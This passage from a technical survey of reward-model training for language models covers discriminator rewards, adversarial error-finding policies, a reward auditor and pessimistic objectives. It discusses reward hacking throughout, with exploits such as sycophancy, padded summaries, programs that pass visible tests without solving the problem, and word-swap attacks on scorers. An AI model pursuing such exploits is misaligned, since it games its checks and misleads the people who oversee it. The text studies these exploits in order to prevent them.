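In the bug-fixing experiment in *Right in the Right Way*, one policy trained on the discriminator's reward alone, without the unit tests. It learned to make small edits, as the human programmers had, but it fixed no more bugs than before. The researchers reason that if correctness were easy to learn from the demonstrations, the discriminator would have worked in place of the tests. Correctness has to be worked out, unlike edit size, which is visible in every example. On the arithmetic puzzle with the flawed check, training on the discriminator alone also led to little cheating but no meaningful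 gain in accuracy.

Taking both responses in each pair from closely related models can reduce marks of origin. Wiliński and colleagues describe an earlier method, Inverse-RLignment, that takes preferred responses from a policy fine-tuned on the demonstrations and rejected responses from the same policy before fine-tuning. The discriminator then has fewer irrelevant differences to find, but the preferred responses are only as good as the fine-tuned policy.

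### Tying the score back to quality

APO's answer is to keep the human comparisons in the reward model's loss. The two-response example shows what this does to the ideal score. Suppose people compare A with B directly and prefer B 70% of the time, although the references are mostly A. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the shares of human comparisons that each response wins, the best score difference becomes

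$$r(A)-r(B)=\log\frac{p_Aq_B+\beta_2w_A}{p_Bq_A+\beta_2w_B}$$

where $\beta_2$ is the weight on the human comparisons. The result depends on that weight and on the policy:

| Weight on human comparisons | Policy gives A 20% of the time | Policy gives A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_2$ = 0 | 2.77 | 0 |
| $\beta_2$ = 1 | 0.24 | −0.63 |
| $\beta_2$ = 10 | −0.66 | −0.82 |
| Human comparisons only | −0.85 | −0.85 |

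Without the human comparisons, the reward is higher for A than for B at first, and then the difference shrinks to zero. With them, the difference moves towards what people prefer as the policy approaches the references, so the policy can still learn to give B. The best evidence for this remedy is APO's ablation, in which removing the human comparisons did the most damage. However, the comparisons help only with responses similar to those people judged.

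Another remedy is to restrict the discriminator's input, as PARED does with its eight features. Starting from the original Qwen model, PARED won 72.1% of comparisons with that model. DPO, which used the full text with the expert's answers as preferred responses and stored policy answers as rejected ones, won only 46.9%. After fine-tuning on the references, the difference was smaller, with PARED at 85.8% and DPO at 82.0%. PARED also trained on fresh samples and DPO did not, so the features may not explain all of PARED's advantage.

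The ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness among those features may account for much of PARED's success. Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies directly on the average of the ratings, with no discriminator. When training started from the original Qwen model, this did as well as PARED (72.4%), but it did worse when training started from the fine-tuned one (73.8%). With a fine-tuned Gemma model it did much better, winning 75.9% of comparisons to PARED's 61.8%. Restricting the features can help, but choosing features that already measure quality may help just as much. A discriminator of this kind can't learn any good habit that its features don't measure.

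Cooper uses the policy's own rule-checked answers as preferred responses instead of references, so an answer better than anything in a reference set still counts as good. Its rejected responses are rewrites, and the reward model could learn to tell responses apart by signs of rewriting. This seems to have done little harm, since the reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed steady during training. No version of Cooper trained on references, so its large advantage over a frozen reward model does not show that rule-checked answers work better than references. Hong and colleagues list the need for a checker as a limitation.

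Less evidence supports filtering the labels. To train Cooper's initial reward model, Hong and colleagues collected 65,000 answers, marked them with both Math-Verify and a language model, Qwen3-4B, and kept the 58,700 on which the two agreed. VARL instead trains its discriminator only on policy responses that pass the check, to avoid training on obviously wrong ones. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the filter, and neither filter addresses cases where a good policy response is ranked below a worse reference.

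The direct solution would be to have a judge compare each policy response with its reference and drop the pairs that the reference does not win. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per synthetic comparison. At that price, checking all of GAD's roughly 2,000 pairs per step would cost $20 to $40 a step, or $32,000 to $64,000 over about 1,600 adversarial steps. Checking a sample would be much cheaper and would at least give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. But a judge good enough to filter the pairs could also label preferences directly, which would make the references less necessary.

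### How each policy update changes the target

In ordinary RLHF, a changing policy affects which of the reward model's errors matter, but the right scores stay the same. People's preference between two answers does not depend on how often the policy gives them. In the density-ratio formula it does, because the policy's own probabilities are in the denominator. In the two-response example, the ideal difference between A and B moves as follows:

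| Share of A in the policy's responses | Ideal score of A minus ideal score of B |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 |
| 50% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0 |
| 90% | −0.81 |

A reward model that was right before a policy update is therefore wrong after it. If the policy steps are large, this can cause an endless cycle. With β = 1/2 instead of 1, the exact policy step overshoots the references and raises A from 20% to 98.5%. The ideal difference is then −2.77, and the next step returns A to 20%. Real updates are much smaller, but the reward model still needs updating as the policy changes.

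Updating the reward model also causes forgetting. If a response appears in neither the references nor the latest samples, no training pair includes it, and nothing keeps its score from changing. Ma and colleagues describe a policy that first hallucinates and then shifts to unhelpful refusals. The latest samples then contain only refusals, so the reward model gets little further training against hallucinations. Its score for them can rise while the policy can still produce them.

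A few flawed references make this problem worse. Suppose 1% of the references contain a certain error. When half of the policy's responses contain it, the error's ideal score is log(0.01/0.5), or −3.9. Once only one response in a thousand contains it, the ideal score is +2.3. Even a perfect reward model would then push the policy to make the error more often, until it was as common as in the references.

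To prevent forgetting, RARO keeps all past expert and policy answers and trains the critic on a mixture of old and new ones. Without the old answers, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as plain fine-tuning (35.7%). This drop is the largest in RARO's ablations and about twice its standard error, which makes it stronger evidence for replaying old answers than the tie result is for using ties.

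### A pool of past comparisons

The method Ma and colleagues propose, persistent negatives, keeps old comparisons in GAD's discriminator training. A pool stores each one complete, with the prompt, the teacher's answer and the student's answer. A fixed share ρ of every discriminator batch comes from the pool and the rest from fresh responses, so the rejected responses follow the mixture

$$q_t^{\rho}=(1-\rho)\,\pi_t+\rho\,h_t$$

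where $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $h_t$ the distribution of stored responses. Old comparisons replace fresh ones instead of adding to them, so the discriminator needs no extra training. The policy still learns only from its fresh responses.

In the earlier example, the policy gives A 20% of the time. If half the stored responses are A and ρ = 0.5, A makes up 35% of the mixture, and the ideal difference falls from 2.77 to log 7.43, or 2.01. A still gets the higher reward, but a temporary drop in how often the policy gives A now affects the reward less.

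The pool can also make the reward slow to adjust. If the policy has reached the references' 80%, the ideal difference on fresh samples is zero, but with the same pool it is 0.77 in favour of A, which pushes the policy past the references. The error shrinks as newer responses enter the pool.

Training on stored comparisons limits forgetting because the loss on the mixture is never less than ρ times the loss on those comparisons. If the loss on them rose to 2.0, the total at ρ = 0.5 would be at least 1.0, however well the discriminator did on fresh samples. Training therefore keeps correcting the old errors for as long as they stay in the pool.

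Whether the pool makes the reward more accurate overall depends on a trade-off between bias and variance. Stored comparisons bias the score away from the ideal for the current policy, but they may also make it vary less from one batch to the next. The pool reduces the mean squared error when

$$\text{bias}^2\;<\;V_{\mathrm{fresh}}-V_{\mathrm{pool}}$$

where $V_{\mathrm{fresh}}$ and $V_{\mathrm{pool}}$ are the variances without and with the pool. In the example, the bias in the score difference is 0.77, which is 0.59 when squared. If the pool cuts the standard deviation of the estimated difference from 1.0 to 0.5, the mean squared error falls from 1.0 to 0.84. If the standard deviation without the pool is only 0.7, the error is 0.49, and no reduction in variance can make up for the bias.

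Ma and colleagues assume that this condition holds, without measuring either side of it, and that training on fresh samples gives the right score on average. Variance doesn't automatically fall, because the batch contains no more pairs than before. A lower error here means a better estimate of the density ratio, which still measures imitation.

### Gains and below-chance dips

The experiments used GAD's published GPT-5-Chat answers and two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ma and colleagues trained each student using GAD with and without the pool, running each version with three random seeds. Both versions started from the same warmed-up models and used the same amount of discriminator training. Three language models rated the answers on four test sets. The score is the student's share of the combined ratings for its answer and a reference answer, so 50% means the two were rated equally.

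| Student | Judge | Fine-tuning only | GAD | GAD with pool | Gain from pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 | 2.0 |

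(The gains are the published ones, and rounding explains the small mismatch in the first row.)

The pool helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, although these are not independent because they share prompts and answers. The gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points are modest but worth having. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, a rise from 48.7% to 49.9% takes the student's rating from about 7.6 to 8.0. Under one judge, GAD alone improved the Qwen student by only 0.1 points over fine-tuning, so nearly all of the improvement came with the pool. The scores are not adjusted for length, which matters because GAD tends to lengthen answers.

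Just before each of 748 updates, Ma and colleagues also measured the discriminator's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the teacher's answer above the student's fresh answer. The ideal score's accuracy would never fall below 50%, so a lower result means that the discriminator has fallen behind the policy. Accuracy dipped below 50% six times without the pool and once with it. With the pool, the lowest accuracy rose from 41.4% to 46.1%, and the standard deviation over the run fell from 8.7 to 6.8 percentage points.

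These figures come from one training run of each version, and each discriminator trained with a different student, so the smoother curve could reflect a steadier student as well as a steadier discriminator. To compare the discriminators directly, the researchers had both final versions score the same eight answers to each of 128 prompts. The average rank correlation was 0.80, so the pool changed which answers earned the most reward. It is still unknown whether those changes caused the better ratings.

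The pool holds 4,096 comparisons, enough for only the last 16 updates, so it no longer contains examples of an error that disappeared 100 updates ago. VARL stores a roughly even sample of earlier responses from the whole run, and RARO keeps everything. Keeping older data guards against older errors but adds bias, because it moves the mixture further from the current policy. How far back the data should go probably depends on how quickly the policy changes and how likely it is to return to an old mistake.

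## Training a separate policy to find the reward model's errors

In APO and GAD, the policy meant for use also supplies the rejected responses, so training corrects an error in the reward model only after that policy has begun to exploit it. Another approach is to train a second policy to find bad responses that the reward model scores highly, correct the reward model with them, and then train the policy meant for use. The second policy has no other use, so its responses can be as bad as the search requires.

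Labelling the errors is difficult because a policy trained to get high scores finds good responses as well as overrated ones. The search therefore needs some sign, other than the score, that a response is bad.

### Disagreement as a label

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech get that sign from a second reward model. In the simplest form of their method, Adv-RM, the two reward models learn from the same comparisons in a different order. They should agree where the data determine the score, but may extrapolate differently elsewhere. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), disagreement within an ensemble is the most common measure of a reward model's uncertainty.

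Disagreement alone is not enough, because two models can both rate a response highly and differ only in how highly. Adv-RM therefore uses a weighted difference between the score $r_1$ of the model under repair and the score $r_2$ of the other:

$$U(x,y)=r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y),\qquad \lambda>1$$

$U$ is largest when the second model gives the response a very low score. Training rewards the adversarial policy for increasing $U$ and heavily penalizes any response whose $r_1$ score is not above the starting policy's average for that prompt.

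A response then becomes training data only if it passes the same test on $r_1$ and its $U$ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for the starting policy's responses. If $U$ were normally distributed, about 2.5% of those responses would meet the $U$ threshold.

Each response that passes becomes the rejected response in a new pair. The preferred response is an ordinary one from the starting policy with an above-average $r_1$ score. The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch on all of them. They then train a new adversarial policy to find errors in the new model. They stopped after two rounds, when the search no longer succeeded.

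### How reliable the labels are

To check the labels, Bukharin and colleagues copied the design of Gao and colleagues. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model in place of people, and their reward models had eight billion parameters. They counted a response as a real error if $r_1$ scored it above average while the gold model scored it nearly two standard deviations below average. By this standard, 73% of the adversarial policy's responses were real errors before filtering and 93% after.

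They also searched three large public reward models for errors and had four annotators judge 50 pairs of responses for each. The annotators agreed that the high-scoring response was the worse one in 79% to 100% of pairs. Most of the flaws were obvious, and they differed from one reward model to the next. Errors found in one model carried over weakly or not at all to the others, so each new reward model needs its own search.

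An automated judge would not always have been a good substitute for the annotators. For one of the three models, people confirmed 83% of the errors, while Llama 3 405B confirmed only 24%.

Disagreement is a poor guide to quality among ordinary responses. In the gold-model experiment, its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 for the starting policy's samples and −0.70 for the adversarial policy's, so it accounted for under 1% of the variation in quality in the first case and about half in the second. Penalising disagreement throughout policy training would therefore add mostly noise at first, but extreme disagreement is a good reason to suspect a response.

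Reward models disagree considerably even on ordinary text. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, all built on one frozen language model, and used them to score standard benchmark responses. The variance between their scores averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about two points. Some of this variance may be harmless, since the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix each model's zero point. Adv-RM standardises the scores before comparing them.

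The −0.70 correlation is also ambiguous, because Bukharin and colleagues use one symbol for both the plain spread between two reward models and the weighted difference $U$. If the correlation refers to $U$, which gives more weight to the second reward model, $r_2$, it may mainly reflect that $r_2$ and the gold model agree about which responses are bad.

### Longer training at three times the cost

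Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies against the repaired reward models. On real preference data, a policy kept improving on its starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the gold-model experiment, quality also declined much less late in training, but its peak was only slightly higher. The main benefit is more leeway in when to stop training, which matters less to someone who can already find the best checkpoint with outside judges.

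Accuracy on a standard benchmark would hardly have revealed the difference, since it rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the pairs are not very diverse. Once an adversarial policy gets high reward by exploiting one flaw, its training does little to push it toward others.

Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF (32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy). Each round of Adv-RM trains another policy and another reward model, which accounts for the whole difference. The total therefore seems to leave out the second reward model needed to measure disagreement. RRM, a much simpler method, adds comparisons with responses written for other prompts and needs no adversarial policy. It was a strong competitor, although training against it was less stable.

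### Auditing the score

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) freezes the reward model and trains a second network, the auditor, to estimate when the reward model's score can be trusted. The auditor takes as input the reward model's internal features for a response, the 4,096 numbers from which the last layer calculates the score. From these features, which can be very different for two responses with the same score, the auditor estimates the probability $A$ that the response is genuinely good.

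In the first stage, an adversarial policy trains for high scores from the reward model and high values of $A$ from the auditor. The auditor's good examples are human-preferred responses that also pass a check specific to the task. Its bad examples come from the adversarial policy, but some of that policy's high-scoring responses may be good, so each gets a suspicion score first:

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

$G$ is the adversarial response's score minus the human-preferred response's score, divided by the score difference between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ compares the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one with the direction from the rejected response to the adversarial one, in the space of internal features. It is 1 when the two directions match. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the adversarial one 4. Then $G$ is 2. If $C$ is 0.9, the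 suspicion score is 0.2, because the adversarial response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred one does. If $C$ is 0.1, the suspicion score is 1.8.

In the second stage, the auditor is frozen too, and the policy meant for use trains on a reduced reward:

$$r_{\mathrm{gated}}(x,y)=r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ was 2 for two tasks and 3 for the third. In a test on responses with nearly equal, high scores, the auditor's output averaged 0.89 for good responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a response at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one at 0.21 keeps 4%.

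Multiplying by $A$ penalizes a suspect response only if its score is positive. A score of −3 would instead rise to about −0.13. The published scores appear to lie between 0 and 1, but an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model would need its scores shifted to be positive first. Because $A$ is never above 1, the gate can lower the reward of an overrated response but cannot raise that of an underrated one.

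### Keeping the auditor in step

Beigi and colleagues use three mechanisms to keep the auditor and the adversarial policy learning at compatible speeds.

The first is the update schedule. For the first 200 steps, the auditor updates once for every five updates of the adversarial policy. After that, it updates only when its average $A$ on that policy's recent responses exceeds 0.5, a sign that it is failing to detect them. GAPT schedules its discriminator's updates in much the same way.

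The second is a replay buffer of 1,000 old adversarial responses. A response enters only if its suspicion score is high and the auditor still rates it as good. When the buffer is full, new responses replace those that the auditor no longer rates as good. Ma and colleagues' pool discards comparisons by age, but this buffer keeps an old exploit for as long as the auditor rates it as good. After the exploit is removed, the auditor could start rating it as good again.

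The third is a slowly updated copy of the auditor, with weights $\xi^*$ that follow the auditor's own weights $\xi$:

$$\xi^*\leftarrow 0.995\,\xi^*+0.005\,\xi$$

The adversarial policy trains against this copy. If the auditor stopped changing, the copy would take about 138 updates to move halfway to it. Sudden changes in the auditor therefore reach the adversarial policy gradually, which helps prevent the kind of cycling in the two-number example of APO's game.

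### Results against retraining

Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploit: sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees; excessive length in summaries; and programs that pass visible tests without solving the problem. They compared the auditor with Adv-RM and with a reward model retrained on the auditor's own adversarial data. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

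| Measure | Starting model | Ordinary PPO | Adv-RM | Retrained on same data | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Overlap with reference summaries | 22.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Gaming of visible tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
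| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The pattern was the same in two other language models of similar size. Retraining on the auditor's adversarial data reduced all three exploits more than Adv-RM did, but slightly lowered usefulness. The auditor reduced the exploits further and kept nearly all the helpfulness of ordinary PPO.

Beigi and colleagues attribute the auditor's lead to its working throughout training, whereas a retrained reward model is a one-time fix. But the auditor is also frozen while the policy meant for use trains, so neither changes in response to that policy. A likelier reason is that the gate removes almost all of the reward for a suspect response, while the Bradley-Terry loss only pushes the response's reward some way below its partner's. The auditor also had good examples that had passed a task-specific check, which Adv-RM did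 not use. The team that designed the auditor also made the comparison, and the tables do not report variation between training runs.

The stabilisers made a moderate difference. Without the 200-step warm-up, gaming of the visible tests rose from 18.4% to 25.5%. It rose to 25.0% with a buffer of 250 responses, and to 21.5% with a copy that followed the auditor twice as fast. All three rates are well below the 32.3% for retraining. No run left out the buffer or the slow copy entirely.

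Training the auditor on one exploit also reduced related ones. An auditor trained only on sycophancy also shortened summaries from 347 tokens to 178. It had a much smaller effect on test gaming, which fell from 61.3% to 48.2%, compared with 19.6% for an auditor trained on programs.

The method requires access to the reward model's internal features and assumes that the reward model does not change. Retraining the reward model would shift those features, so the auditor would probably need retraining too.

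### Errors made by altering text

Simple alterations to existing text can also expose errors. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, study reward models alongside the models that search engines use to rank passages. Both kinds of model score text, and both fail when they score a rejected or irrelevant text above a good one.

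For several kinds of alteration, training adds a penalty whenever an altered copy $\tilde y$ scores higher than the original:

$$\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y)-r(x,y)\big)^2$$

This needs neither a second reward model nor a judge, because damaging a text rarely improves it. Tamber and colleagues then searched for edits that lifted a rejected response above the preferred one, allowing up to 512 steps. They also inserted unrelated sentences into preferred responses and counted how often the score rose. For a three-billion-parameter reward model, the failure rates were:

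| Training against | Random edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Natural-looking word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combination, which also includes small perturbations of the model's internal word representations, did best overall. Training on one kind of alteration protected unevenly against the others. In one of the search models, training against random edits was associated with more failures on inserted sentences. No method gave complete protection. Natural-looking swaps still succeeded 97% of the time against the combination, although they took an average of 83 edits instead of 49.

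Tamber and colleagues also warn that a small search makes a model look safer than it is. Adversarial training seemed to reduce failures much more when the search used fewer candidates and steps. The same caution applies to Adv-RM's stopping rule, because a reward model that resists Adv-RM's search after two rounds might still fail under another kind of search.

The benefit for policy training was small. With eight-billion-parameter models, the policy trained with the combined reward model won 46% of comparisons against the policy trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 40% to 43%, depending on the KL penalty. It also stayed closer to the reference policy. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model also beat the starting model, so these runs do not show whether the method prevents a serious collapse.

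### What ordinary policy training misses

Bukharin and colleagues compared their adversarial policy with one trained for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. On held-out prompts, this overtrained policy produced a real error by the strict gold-model standard 1.3% of the time. The adversarial policy did so every time, though it had four tries per prompt and only the one with the largest $U$ counted. For the three public reward models, people confirmed errors in 18% to 24% of the overtrained policy's pairs.

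An ordinary policy can raise its score by giving better answers, and even when it exploits the reward model, its answers are often usable. The overtrained policy's responses, for example, were often good apart from quirks such as too much formatting. The adversarial policy's reward favours responses that the second model scores badly, so the policy finds errors that ordinary training might reach much later or never. Some of those errors may not matter to the policy meant for use, but the longer stable training suggests that enough of them did.

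The search should therefore help most when the policy will train for a long time, or when several policies will share one reward model, which spreads the computation across them. It should also help with exploits that are rare at the start of training, such as the padded answer that appears once in a thousand responses in the egg-boiling example. If the policy only imitates the best of four samples, the search is probably not worth three times the computation. Samples from the policy itself are still more direct evidence of its current behavior.

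The search is also limited by what the opponent can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to put mistakes into correct steps of mathematical solutions, and a reward model to detect them. A program labels each altered step by comparing it with a reference solution, so the labels do not depend on disagreement between reward models. Training alternates between the two models, with five updates each, and the reward model also trains on mistakes from earlier generators.

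The reward model then guided four language models on five mathematics benchmarks. Their published scores averaged 2.3 points higher than with the strongest trained alternative, although the paper's text gives the gain as 3.4. Enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the reward model. The reward model still accepted solutions that applied a theorem whose conditions were not met, and the researchers suspect the generator struggled to produce such mistakes.

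In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model's own scores to steer text generation towards responses that it misjudges, instead of training a separate policy to find them.

### Errors that all the reward models share

In the egg-boiling example, suppose a second reward model trained on the same comparisons also gives the padded answer a 3. With λ = 2, that answer's $U$ is 3 − 6 = −3. The correct answer scores 1 under both models, so its $U$ is −1. The adversarial policy would get less reward for the padded answer than for the correct one, so the search would move away from the shared error. If the second model had given the padded answer its true score of −1, its $U$ would have been 5.

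This is an instance of the limit Afrin and Shihab proved for ensembles, that disagreement does not reveal an error all the reward models share.

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad response that every reward model rates highly. This risk was especially high in their gold-model experiment, because the two reward models differed only in the order of their training data. For the public reward models, they used a separately developed model as the second one, which should share fewer errors with the first.

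Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's worse results than their auditor's on sycophancy and test gaming to biases shared by the two reward models. That is plausible, though they did not measure how far the models' errors overlapped. Their own method can also miss biases in the preference data. If annotators often preferred flattering answers, flattery lies along the direction from rejected to preferred responses, so a flattering response gets a low suspicion score. They accept that faults in the preference data may need other remedies.

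Only outside evidence can reveal errors that all the reward models share, and one outside judge is not enough to measure them. Afrin and Shihab prove that random errors in the judge's scores look exactly like a shared error. Two outside judges would solve this if their errors were independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. In practice, the scores of two judges from different model families had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answer.

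## Choosing the worst reward consistent with the data

An ensemble contains only the reward functions that training happened to produce, and these may all extrapolate in the same way. Many other reward functions also fit the human comparisons. In the egg-boiling example, no comparison includes a padded answer, so giving one a score of −1 fits the data as well as giving it a score of 3. The standard response in offline reinforcement learning is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the data, then choosing the policy that scores highest. The game between policy and reward model is one way to find this policy.

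### An answer nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. Annotators preferred A to B, and no comparison includes C. Two reward functions both give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, so they fit the data equally well, but one gives C a score of 3 and the other gives it −2.

Ordinary reward modelling returns a single function, and nothing in the data determines which. If it returns the first, the best policy always answers C. The worst-case rule instead compares each policy with a baseline under both functions. With A as the baseline, the policies' leads are:

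| Policy | If C scores 3 | If C scores −2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always C | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Half A, half C | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The rule therefore keeps the policy at A. If C really deserves a 3, the policy gives up two points by staying there. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem that a pessimistic policy avoids whatever the data cover poorly, even where the true value is high.

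Without a baseline, the opponent could lower every score by a hundred and fit the data just as well. The baseline's lead over itself is zero under every reward function, so the chosen policy's worst-case lead is at least zero. If the true reward function is among those considered, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline.

That floor can be poor. With C as the baseline, a policy that always answers C has a lead of zero under both reward functions, while A trails C by two points under the first. The worst-case rule therefore selects C, even though nobody judged that answer.

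### The search inside APO

Before *Adversarial Preference Optimization* substitutes the Bradley-Terry loss for the raw score difference, its reward-model step minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{P_{\mathrm{gold}}}[r]+\beta_2\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_P)$$

For a fixed policy, this is the worst-case search with the reference responses as the baseline.

A simple case shows how pessimistic the result is. Take a policy that always gives one kind of answer, and suppose this kind wins a share $p$ of its human comparisons with answers like the references. Let those comparisons make up a share $w$ of the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives the win probability that the reward model ends up predicting for the policy:

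$$\text{raw difference: } p-\frac{1}{\beta_2 w}\qquad\qquad \text{Bradley-Terry loss: } \frac{p\,w}{w+1/\beta_2}$$

With $\beta_2$ = 10, the apparent setting in APO's released code, and an observed win rate of 73%, the predictions are:

| Share of the comparisons | Raw difference | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 61% |
| 20% | 23% | 49% |
| 10% | No lower limit | 37% |
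| None | No lower limit | No lower limit |

Both versions penalise an answer more heavily when people compared it less often. The Bradley-Terry version, a milder form of the worst-case search, works as if the answer had lost extra comparisons equal in number to a tenth of the dataset.

### A guarantee that needs only partial coverage

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, proved what such a search can achieve. Their objective puts the policy on the outside:

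$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_b)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}$$

The response $y$ comes from the policy, and $y_b$ comes from the baseline. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average Bradley-Terry loss on the human preference pairs, and $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\beta_2$ in APO.

The result depends on how well the data cover a policy. Let $\Delta^*$ be the true score difference between two responses and $\Delta_r$ the difference under a candidate reward function. The coverage coefficient is

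$$C(\pi)=\sup_r\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y_b}\big[\Delta^*-\Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(\Delta^*-\Delta_r)^2\big]}}$$

or zero if this is negative. The numerator is the candidate's average error about the policy's lead over the baseline, and the denominator is its typical error on the pairs that people judged. A finite coefficient means that a reward function cannot be right about the judged pairs and wrong about the policy. In the three-answer example with B as the baseline, always answering A has a coefficient of 1, because the data contain exactly that comparison. Always answering C has an infinite one.

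Suppose the true reward function is one that the reward model can represent, and all scores lie between 0 and $R$. Then for any policy π with finite coverage, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,\big(C(\pi)^2+1\big)\,\iota+4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{4\sqrt N}$$

where $J$ is the mean true reward, $N$ the number of comparisons, and ι a factor that grows with the complexity of the reward model. Four times as much data halves the bound. The data have to cover only the good policy that one hopes to match, and can miss any number of bad ones.

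*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains why partial coverage is enough. Picking the option with the highest estimate can go wrong if any option is overrated, while picking the one with the highest lower bound loses only as much as that bound underrates the best option.

The theorem is useful for understanding what the error depends on, but its bound is far too loose for planning a dataset. If scores range from 0 to 5, the coverage coefficient and ι are both set to a generous 1, and the KL term is ignored, guaranteeing a loss of at most one point would require about 750 million comparisons.

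### From the worst case to a supervised loss

Solving this objective directly would mean finding a new worst reward function for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues avoid that by swapping the order, so that the minimum over reward functions is on the outside. The inner maximum is then the standard RLHF problem, whose solution is $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$ and whose value is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. What remains inside the bracket, apart from the data loss, is

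$$-\,r(x,y_b)+\beta\log Z_r(x)$$

As in DPO, the score can be written through the policy that is best for it, $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_r(x)$. Substituting this cancels $Z_r$ and leaves $-\beta\log\pi_r(y_b\mid x)$ plus a constant. The whole game collapses into one loss on the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y_b\mid x)\big]$$

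The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline responses. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline and call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

The paper's three-response example shows what the extra supervised term does. With one comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$, DPO's loss is lowest when the policy never gives $b$. The loss doesn't limit how often the policy gives an unseen response $c$, so a policy that gives $a$ and $c$ half the time each also minimizes it. Adding the supervised term moves all the probability to $a$.

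In experiments with two seven-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's 56% and 54% of the time. With 150 prompts per model, neither figure is clearly different from 50%. RPO also kept the probability of the preferred responses higher during training, but its added loss directly trains the model to do this, so the result is weak evidence of less reward hacking.

Later comparisons by other groups are less favourable. Rashidinejad and Tian tested DPO with a supervised term in four settings, and it scored below plain DPO in three of them on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, found that RPO did worse than DPO on film reviews and on Reddit summaries, where RPO beat human-written summaries 34.0% of the time and DPO 38.8%. Both groups were promoting their own methods, and the weight on the supervised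 term may have suited neither task. Even so, the reduction is more convincing mathematically than as a practical training method.

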